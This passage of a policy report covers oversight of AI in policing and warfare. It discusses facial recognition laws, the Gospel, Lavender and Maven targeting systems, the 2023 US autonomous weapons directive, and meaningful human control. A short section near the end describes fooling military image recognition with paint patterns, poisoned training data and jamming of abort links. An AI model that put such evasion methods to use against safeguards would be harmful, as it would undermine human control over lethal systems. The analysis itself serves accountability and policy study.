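The approval rule has a large exception. It does not apply when police first try to identify a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A search with a CCTV picture of an unknown burglar would probably fall under this exception, and the wrongful arrests of Choudhury and of Robert Dillon in Florida both began with such a search. In these cases, the ban on relying solely on a match would protect people more than the approval rule would.

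### American state and local laws

The United States has no general federal statute on police facial recognition, so the rules vary from place to place. Several states bar officers from arresting someone because of a match alone. Washington's 2020 law, one of the most detailed, does not allow a match to be the only basis for probable cause, the standard of evidence for an arrest. Police there need a warrant to identify people in real time, except in emergencies or when they have a court order to find a missing person. Agencies that use the software for decisions with legal effects must first test it in the conditions in which they will use it, not only in a laboratory.

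Virginia's 2022 law requires an algorithm to have achieved at least 98% true positives in a laboratory test by NIST, with little variation between demographic groups. The true positive rate measures how often software finds the right person, so it doesn't show how often the software matches the wrong person. The Police National Database's algorithm would meet the 98% requirement even at a threshold where it often returned false matches for Black women. The demographic requirement should help exclude such an algorithm if testers measure false matches as well as missed ones.

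Virginia also bars police from citing a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause. They must rely on other evidence, such as a witness picking the suspect from a line-up, but the judge may then not learn that the suspect was in the line-up only because software had matched him. Maryland's 2024 law lets police cite a match only alongside independently obtained evidence. It limits searches to listed crimes and requires prosecutors to tell defendants about any search. Massachusetts police generally need a court order to run a search. San Francisco has banned its police from using the technology since 2019.

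Police can easily satisfy a rule that a match cannot be the *sole* basis for an arrest. Dillon's arrest would arguably have met it, because a witness had picked him from a line-up. A rule like Maryland's is stronger if courts recognise that such a line-up is not independent of the search. Detroit's settlement removes that uncertainty by requiring independent evidence before police hold a line-up.

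People in states without such a law can still sue under the Constitution, as Alain Vizcay Osorio is doing in Kentucky. But a lawsuit comes after the arrest, and it may fail, as Porcha Woodruff's did in the district court.

### The police case and the evidence for safeguards

British police argue that live facial recognition finds dangerous people they would otherwise miss. The Met made 962 arrests with it in the year to September 2025, and TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports a later claim of more than 3,000 in two years. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their restrictions, though police may also see value in checking that the other 79 were complying.

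The Met also credits the technology with reducing crime. During the Croydon pilot, which led to 173 arrests, crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The Home Office gives no figures for a similar area without cameras, so some or all of the fall might have happened anyway. The arrests are better evidence of a benefit, especially where the suspects were wanted for rape or kidnap, but they do not show how many of the suspects ordinary policing would have found. In November 2026 the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine whether police technology, including live facial recognition, was delivering its intended benefits.

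Independent testing combined with a suitable match threshold has the best evidence behind it of any safeguard. Laboratory tests revealed bias in the Police National Database's algorithm and pointed to a higher threshold as a remedy. But police chiefs soon reversed the increase, so a law that requires testing without saying who must act on the results could still leave the choice of threshold to them.

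The case for requiring independent evidence is based more on known mistakes than on measured results. Such evidence would probably have cleared Choudhury, and it suggested that Dillon was the wrong person. No police force has shown how many wrongful arrests a strict rule prevents, or how many correct ones. Detroit ran fewer searches after adopting such a rule, which made mistakes less likely simply because police had fewer matches to act on.

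No one has tested whether requiring a judge's approval reduces false matches. A judge can stop police from scanning a protest or adding minor offenders to a watchlist, but approves the deployment before any alerts arrive. Even if police had needed approval for the London Bridge deployment, the system could still have wrongly matched Thompson to his brother. Independent approval mainly limits how many people police scan and why, which matters even when every match is correct.

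The proposed injunction is also untested, and the new regulator would need evidence that a system was failing to seek one. In Essex, that evidence came from studies the force had commissioned itself. If a force never commissioned such a study, the regulator would have much less evidence to show a judge, unless it could run its own tests. The twelve groups want the regulator to be able to audit police systems in depth, and want forces to publish how many matches led to arrests, convictions and wrongful identifications.

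## Does approving AI-recommended targets amount to control?

An officer who must approve every target can stop any strike he reviews. But by the time a target reaches him, other people and their software have determined which data to collect, what makes someone suspicious and how high a score must be to put someone on the list. His approval gives him control only if he can find out whether a recommendation is wrong and is free to reject it.

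### How data becomes a strike

Armed forces have used computers in targeting for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) explain in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that older systems follow fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and people often struggle to trace how these systems turn inputs into outputs.

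*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a hypothetical example of a newer system. Analysts ask it for targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy messages, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed soldiers moving. It returns a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only weapons already in position. The only available bomb has a larger blast radius, so the system raises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the extra risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

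People can change the outcome at each step.

| Step | What the system or staff do | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Software combines phone records, images and reports | Remove bad data, such as a phone number that has changed hands |
| Scoring | Software rates how closely a person or building resembles known targets | Choose the examples it learns from and the features it counts |
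| Nomination | Everything above a threshold goes on a list | Raise or lower the threshold |
| Human review | An analyst examines the nomination | Reject it or ask for more evidence |
| Legal check | A lawyer and commander weigh military value against civilian harm | Change the weapon or the timing, or refuse |
| Strike | A crew or operator attacks | Call it off if the target has left or civilians have arrived |

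Early choices, such as where to set the threshold for nominating targets, affect far more people than later ones. Moving the threshold can add or remove thousands of names, while an analyst who rejects a nomination may save one household. Sylvia (2025) argues that, with a good system, a high threshold would reduce deaths from mistaken identity, but a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

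The later checks may also depend on the software. If it estimates that four people live in a house where nine are sleeping, the lawyer and commander will weigh the wrong number of deaths, however careful they are. For this reason, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) rejects the common assumption that such systems merely assist human decisions.

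### What Israeli officers told reporters

The best-known examples are Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, two systems that Israel used in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender holds information about people. Most of the public detail comes from two investigations by the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call.

The first, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in November 2023 and drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One, who had worked in the army's targeting division, compared it to a factory. He said staff had no time to examine targets in depth and their superiors judged them by how many they produced. A former officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

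Six intelligence officers told Abraham (2024, *‘Lavender’*) that the Lavender software learned the characteristics of known militants, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be one. In earlier wars, the army had attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers had investigated each of them individually. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, which meant finding tens of thousands of people it had not been tracking.

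According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's results by hand about two weeks into the war and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying evidence. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. If the target was a man, B. could bomb his house, subject to an assessment of civilian harm.

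If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. A random sample of 300 would put the true rate between 7% and 13%, so sampling error matters less than the score threshold. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that a looser definition of a militant included police officers and civil defence workers. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so more than 10% of them were probably civilians. The error rate also depends on whom the checkers counted as militants. One source asked whether the term covered someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without pay.

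### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. The IDF (2024) describe Gospel as a tool that suggests which buildings an analyst should study, and Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence on members of armed groups. They say neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must assess the expected civilian harm before deciding whether to strike. The IDF last updated their description in October 2026.

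In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF said they did not use AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to footage that +972 obtained. He added that people make the final decisions. He was describing a system that the army had used in 2021, which may not have been Lavender.

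Much of the denial describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be accurate. Police in Florida and Southampton similarly arrested the wrong men even though their rules told them to look for other evidence.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Gospel helps to produce targets quickly | The IDF, in a November 2023 statement |
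| In 2021, AI raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day | Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, in a published interview |
| An Israeli unit ranked people by their likeness to militants | The head of its AI centre, in a recorded lecture |
| An analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander must each approve | The IDF, describing their rules |
| Lavender marked 37,000 people, about 10% of them wrongly | Unnamed officers; the IDF deny that it is a list of people to attack |
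| Reviews took about 20 seconds | One unnamed officer; the IDF say an independent examination is compulsory |

The officers' accounts deserve some weight because they are specific and come from six people with direct experience. Part of the story is also supported by three people who told the Washington Post that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to the Jerusalem Post. These sources were also unnamed, however, and may overlap with Abraham's. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the officers' claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check either side's account unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

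### Did commanders set the error rate?

Kahn and colleagues later wrote that the early reports of officers making decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 article by Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

This affects who was responsible more than what happened to a wrongly marked man. If a commander decides that 90% accuracy is good enough for low-ranking targets and drops the requirement to examine the evidence, a 20-second check is the natural result. Abraham's sources described much the same thing, and one said that the army treated mistakes "statistically", so an officer could proceed without knowing whether the machine was right about a particular person. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (*Israel's AI targeting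 of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors*, 2024) that if things were going wrong, the cause was people setting the wrong rules, not malfunctioning machines.

On this account, commanders controlled the list as a whole, since they chose how many mistakes to tolerate and could have chosen fewer. But nobody controlled the individual cases. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, which a check of the target's sex would not reveal. The IDF's own rules require an individual assessment of each strike, so setting an acceptable average error rate does not satisfy them.

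### Maven and the war against Iran

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison does not show whether the smaller team made more or fewer mistakes. Sensors and communications also improved over those two decades, so Maven may not account for all of the saving in labour.

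In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Information that had taken hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. The speed of delivery does not show how long anyone spent checking the information, how many recommendations officers rejected or how many of the targets came from the software.

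These accounts do not establish whether AI contributed to any strike that killed civilians in Iran. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such systems could misidentify civilian sites or underestimate civilian deaths, and Shereshevsky mentions reports that the systems played a central role in American and Israeli operations there. Neither source cites an inquiry that traced a particular strike to an AI error or ruled one out.

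To settle the matter, investigators would need to know whether the software proposed the site, how old its data were, and what the reviewers saw and changed. An out-of-date map could cause the same mistaken strike with or without AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs that would let investigators reconstruct what a system recommended and why.

### How much review fits into a day?

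One reviewer working eight hours has 480 minutes to divide among the day's targets. The table assumes that he takes no breaks and does no other work.

| Targets in eight hours | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 minutes |
| 100 | 4.8 minutes |
| 500 | 58 seconds |
| 1,440 | 20 seconds |

The number of targets alone does not show that a review was hasty, because an army can add reviewers. One person reviewing Kochavi's 100 targets a day would have less than five minutes for each, but he said the targeting division had hundreds of staff. If 100 of them reviewed targets, each could spend a full day on one target.

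Finding enough staff to review Lavender's reported list would have been harder. Spending 9.6 minutes on each of its 37,000 names would take 20 reviewers 37 working days. At 20 seconds each, they would finish in just over ten hours, which gives an army in a hurry a reason to prefer the shorter check.

More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look for the errors that the system makes. Suppose software marks 900 militants and 100 civilians as targets, and 30 of the civilians are women. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex removes those 30 and approves the other 70 civilians. He would still approve all 70 if he spent ten minutes on each check instead of 20 seconds. To catch them, he would need different information, such as evidence that a target's phone had changed owners.

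Even a very short review can be genuine. If the software labels a vehicle a rocket launcher but an officer sees a red crescent on its roof, he needs only a few seconds to reject the target.

The officer must also feel able to reject a target. B. said that commanders shouted at officers to bring them more targets. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) add in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that an officer can also be pushed to approve a target by fear of blame. If he overrides the software and is wrong, his superiors may blame him personally, but if he accepts a bad recommendation, he can blame the AI. In a recent experiment, Israeli personnel were warier of AI advice than of an analyst's, but given these pressures, that result is weak evidence about officers whose commanders count approved targets.

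An officer can agree with the software without reviewing the target carefully. In a statement quoted in NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, the IDF said its goal for Gospel was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. A match is reassuring if the analyst reached his conclusion separately, but if he saw the recommendation first and looked for reasons to support it, the two will match whether or not the target is right.

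### Extending meaningful human control

States have mostly discussed "meaningful human control" for weapons that select their own targets. Amoroso and colleagues argue for applying the same standard to decision-support systems, because a person who signs off on a recommendation without being able to test it cannot guard against the system's failures. They would require that people be able to check what the system has inferred, form a considered judgement about its advice, assess the likely effects of acting on it and filter out what is wrong.

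They distinguish two reasons why people may lack the time to do this. In a nuclear attack, a missile may land less than 30 minutes after launch, so the shortage of time is inherent. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders longer to think. But if software identifies a launch five minutes sooner and officials then need eight minutes to rule out a false alarm, they lose three minutes overall.

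In Gaza, according to the reports, commanders themselves created the shortage by pressing officers to keep pace with the software. That pressure is easier to remedy because a commander can assign more reviewers or accept fewer targets.

Amoroso and colleagues propose three measures. Designers should build systems that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and warn them when they are likely to over-rely on the machine. Armed forces should state who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach officers to question the system as well as operate it. They would prefer a treaty that contains these measures, but they expect the major powers to resist, so they suggest national military manuals as a fallback.

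Their proposal is more persuasive than their legal verdict on Gaza. They conclude that Israel failed to take the precautions required by the law of war, and that a 10% error rate meant accepting that it would almost certainly hit unlawful targets. Both conclusions rely on the disputed accounts of unnamed officers. Human analysts identifying thousands of people would also make mistakes, so the error rate alone cannot show that a method is unlawful. If the accounts are true, the stronger complaint is that officers stopped checking for errors that they knew occurred and could have caught.

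American policy has a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover systems that recommend targets. They propose extending it to these systems, naming one accountable person for each engagement, and requiring a careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. Such a rule would sacrifice some of the speed that makes these systems attractive. It would also need to define "careful", because otherwise a 20-second check might satisfy it.

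### Can the software protect civilians?

Defenders of these systems say that they can help soldiers tell civilians from combatants. An analyst searching by hand may miss a report that a family has moved into a building, while software that gathers every report on that building could show it to him. The software could also suggest a smaller weapon or a time when the street is empty. Shereshevsky, who worries about the systems for other reasons, accepts that they may help soldiers distinguish civilians from combatants. *Beyond The Headlines* (2024), a commentary on the IDF's systems, argues that the criticism of Gospel rests partly on misunderstandings of how armed forces work.

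People under stress also make bad decisions. B., who had lost people he knew on 7 October, told Abraham he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by NZ Herald, the IDF said its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made human decisions more accurate.

The IDF's published account does not support that claim with error rates for analysts working with and without the tools. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more precise but says the evidence from Gaza points to speed more than accuracy.

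A more accurate system can still lead to more mistaken attacks if an army uses it to attack more often. Suppose analysts propose 100 targets and get 15 wrong, while software proposes 1,000 and gets 100 wrong. The software's error rate is 10%, compared with the analysts' 15%, but it makes more than six times as many mistakes. If the army attacked only 100 of the software's targets, chosen at random, about ten of those attacks would be mistaken. Civilians benefit from the better accuracy only if commanders limit attacks enough that the total number of mistakes falls.

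### When every target is lawful

Even a system that made no mistakes could increase the suffering in a war. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that the law of war has always relied on unwritten restraint. It permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one. Armies have left many alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find them all. Software that finds targets far faster than analysts removes that last reason.

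The rule of proportionality does little to prevent this, because it judges each attack separately. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose an army carries out 100 proportionate attacks that each kill two civilians. If software lets it carry out 5,000 similar attacks, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 10,000, and every attack may still be lawful.

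Shereshevsky and Shany suggest a stricter rule for attacks that involve decision-support systems. One version would presume an attack unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow such attacks only against high-value targets.

The second version would do more to limit the total, since a fixed threshold would still allow an army to carry out thousands of attacks that each fell just below it. A threshold might even encourage such attacks. One of +972's sources said that when the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", officers had authority to strike every target where they expected to kill five civilians or fewer. The IDF deny approving strikes by category, but the account shows how soldiers could treat a maximum as permission. The proposed rule would need to require that attacks below the threshold still pass the ordinary proportionality test.

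Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would struggle to agree on which targets are high-value. Defenders might also respond by placing more fighters among civilians, knowing the expected harm would make an attack unlawful.

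## What must an autonomous weapon satisfy before it is used?

Nobody approves the particular target of an autonomous weapon, and the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The people who design, test, approve and launch the weapon therefore have to make in advance the judgements an officer would make when reviewing a recommended target before an attack.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. The United States also has a detailed policy on how its armed forces may develop and use them.

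### The law that already applies

Three rules govern every attack. The rule of distinction allows forces to attack only combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they bring. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that it would break either of the other rules.

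Before adopting a new weapon, a state must also determine whether the law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This duty, called weapons review, comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept distinction and proportionality as binding, and American policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

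| Rule | What someone must judge | When, if the weapon picks the target later |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is this a military target? | Designers decide what the software counts as a target, and the commander decides where it will look |
| Proportionality | Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Before launch, for every attack the weapon might make |
| Precautions | Can we check further, reduce the harm or cancel? | Before launch, and during the attack only if someone can watch and intervene |
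| Weapons review | Can forces use this weapon lawfully? | Before adoption, and again after a significant change |

Suppose a commander launches a drone that will search a valley for two hours and attack anything its software classifies as a rocket launcher. When he launches it, a farm in the valley is empty. After 90 minutes a family returns, and a rocket launcher pulls in beside their house. The launcher is still a lawful target, but the commander based his estimate of civilian harm on an empty farm. He can reconsider the attack only if he is watching and still has contact with the drone so that he can recall it.

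Distinction is much easier to automate for military radars than for people. Military radars emit signals that few civilian objects produce, and the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack them since the early 1990s. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is protected from attack, so a weapon that targets people would have to recognise surrender and serious injury as well as uniforms.

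The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has warned that autonomous weapons make that law harder to follow because their effects are hard to predict and limit, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. A commander can't judge whether civilian harm would be excessive without predicting roughly where the weapon will strike and who might be nearby. The law does not specify how precise that prediction must be, and states disagree about this, among other issues.

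### How the American directive works

The Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies a weapon that picks its own targets as autonomous, even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. For example, a ship's crew facing 20 incoming missiles has less time to consider each target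 than a commander hunting for tanks.

This wording does not require anyone to approve each target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, and the revision didn't change that. Someone could satisfy the wording by choosing the target type, area and time limit before launch.

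An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Operators must have training in its capabilities and limits.

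Most new autonomous weapons must also pass two reviews by senior officials.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the system, its controls and the training allow for it |
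| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and developers can reprogram the system quickly to correct errors |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if developers substantially change its algorithm, mission, operating environment or kinds of target, or if they expect the enemy to respond in a substantially different way.

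The 2012 version already had a review process. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group that made the process easier to follow, without imposing major new limits on weapons development.

### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, so where that category ends affects which weapons need it. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group its operator selected or choosing targets itself.

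Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles are also exempt when they attack objects such as missiles. For crewed vehicles and occupied bases, the exemption applies only to urgent or overwhelming attacks. The exemption is reasonable because a missile may leave too little time for a person to approve each interception. But it covers the kind of defence involved in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which killed friendly aircrew. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review.

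The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". A waiver leaves the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement in place, but the directive doesn't limit how long it lasts or require the department to publish it. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

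### Did the Pentagon revise the directive in 2026?

In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews of it. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), called for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also required AI to be reliable and controllable and kept commanders responsible for its lawful use. The deadline passed in September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

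Other decisions suggest that the Pentagon expects to use more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine. According to the new text, future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine passage is about future wars.

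The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, created the project at the end of September to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military expands, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test available, but it reveals a wrong attack only after the attack has happened.

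### What Congress might require

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write much of the directive into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change those parts without Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would also have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

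The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, from which the military could learn about problems too rare to appear in tests. It would forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft also relies on an independent testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. As of October, Congress had not settled the final bill.

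Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum for a mission if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond immediately would be exempt. The group cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a basic understanding of a situation and gain little after about seven. Part of that research is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars.

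Five seconds looks too short even by the group's own reasoning. The group argues that Patriot crews with ten seconds or less could not assess and override a recommendation, so it made little difference whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. It accepts that time alone does not guarantee real oversight, and also calls for training and better displays. Its proposal is stronger in requiring a person in the loop by default, so that commanders would need to justify each exception. The Senate committee's draft has no such default.

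### What can tests prove?

Suppose engineers show a weapon's software 30,000 civilian vehicles and it never mistakes one for a launcher. If the trials were independent and resembled the conditions in which the weapon will operate, this is good evidence that the error rate is below about one in 10,000. It does not prove that the software will never make the mistake.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

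| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Running 30,000 live trials at ten a day would take more than eight years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the engineers would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. They can run that many in a simulation, but the result applies to the real world only as far as the simulation resembles it.

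The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand frames from one video of one lorry are closer to one trial than to thirty thousand, because if the software classifies the first frame correctly, it will probably classify the rest correctly. The engineers would need to vary the vehicles, backgrounds, distances and weather.

Whether one failure in 10,000 is acceptable depends on how often the weapon could fail. At that rate, a weapon that examines 500 civilian vehicles on each of 100 flights could make about five wrong attacks. The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting military objectives, and it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum standards of reliability.

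Tests are most useful when the right answer is known. For example, engineers can check whether the software distinguishes a lorry from a launcher because they choose which one to show it. Tests are much less useful for proportionality. Two experienced commanders might disagree about whether destroying a launcher justifies the risk to a family, so there may be no agreed answer to score the weapon against.

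### Why a good test record may not last

A clean trial record is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in conditions the trials left out. Suppose a weapon passes 30,000 trials in clear weather, where its true error rate is one in 10,000, but was never tested in snow, where the rate is one in 50. If only 5% of the vehicles it examines are in snow, its overall error rate is about one in 900, more than ten times the rate in clear weather.

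Maven, the American targeting system, had a similar problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Maven's image recognition was trained mainly on data from Afghanistan. When the military tried to use it to track refugees in Ukraine, it worked badly until developers added satellite images of the country. In that case, there was time to notice the problem and retrain the software, but an autonomous weapon might attack before anyone noticed.

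Software updates raise the same difficulty, because the trials tested the old version. An update might help the weapon recognise launchers in snow but make it worse at recognising ambulances. If developers released a new version every month, they would need about 1,000 trials a day to repeat the full test each time. The directive requires further testing after changes, with automated tools where feasible, to check that critical safety features still work. It also requires developers to be able to reprogram AI weapons rapidly. Both requirements make sense, but the more often developers reprogram a weapon, the less of the original test evidence still applies.

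An enemy can undermine the test result more than either of these, because he can choose the conditions. Suppose a certain pattern of paint makes the software classify any vehicle as an ambulance, but appears in only one of every 50,000 ordinary scenes. A test of 30,000 scenes has about a 55% chance of never including it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on all his launchers. He could also make civilian vehicles look like targets, so that the weapon wastes its ammunition on them and turns opinion against the side that launched it.

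Researchers have fooled image-recognition software by putting tape on a road sign. An enemy might also corrupt a weapon's training data, and the weapon might still pass its tests if the test examples came from the same corrupted data. The directive requires testing against an adapting enemy, which helps, especially if a separate team is free to look for weaknesses. But that team can report only the weaknesses it finds, so the 3/*n* bound does not apply to those an enemy might find later.

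### Tracking and tracing

Even a reliable weapon may not be under anyone's control. In a 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. One, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. A weapon fails this condition if its commander wants to spare civilians but it does not respond to a family entering the building it is about to attack.

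Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also recognise that others could hold them responsible for the outcome. A signature alone does not meet this condition. In one of the 2003 Patriot incidents, an officer ordered launchers to readiness, apparently without realising or remembering that this would make them fire.

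These conditions do not require a person to approve every target. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon under tight, well-understood limits might meet both conditions. An operator who approves targets he doesn't understand may fail the tracing condition. The philosophers' account does not specify how tight the limits should be, but it gives a reason for four limits.

The first limit is on the type of target. A weapon that attacks only military radars has to assess fewer facts than one that attacks people, because a radar cannot surrender. It might still attack a radar beside a hospital, so this limit alone does not ensure that an attack is proportionate.

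The second and third limits, on area and duration, determine how much can differ from what the commander expected. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If it searches a short stretch of road for ten minutes and scans 20 civilian lorries, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2%. At the same error rate, if it searches a whole district for a day and scans 3,000, the chance is about 95%, unless it uses up its ammunition on real launchers first. A commander can also check a short stretch of road for civilians shortly before launch, but not a whole district.

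The fourth limit is that someone must be able to abort the attack. This lets people respond to facts the weapon ignores, if they can see those facts and have time to act. The ability to abort is hardest to guarantee when an enemy jams the radio link, which is also when armies have the strongest reason to want autonomy. If the link may fail, the weapon needs a limit that works without it, such as a timer that ends the search after ten minutes without contact. The enemy could then defeat the weapon by jamming it for ten minutes, so a commander has to decide how much effectiveness to give up for this safeguard.

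### What states agreed in Geneva

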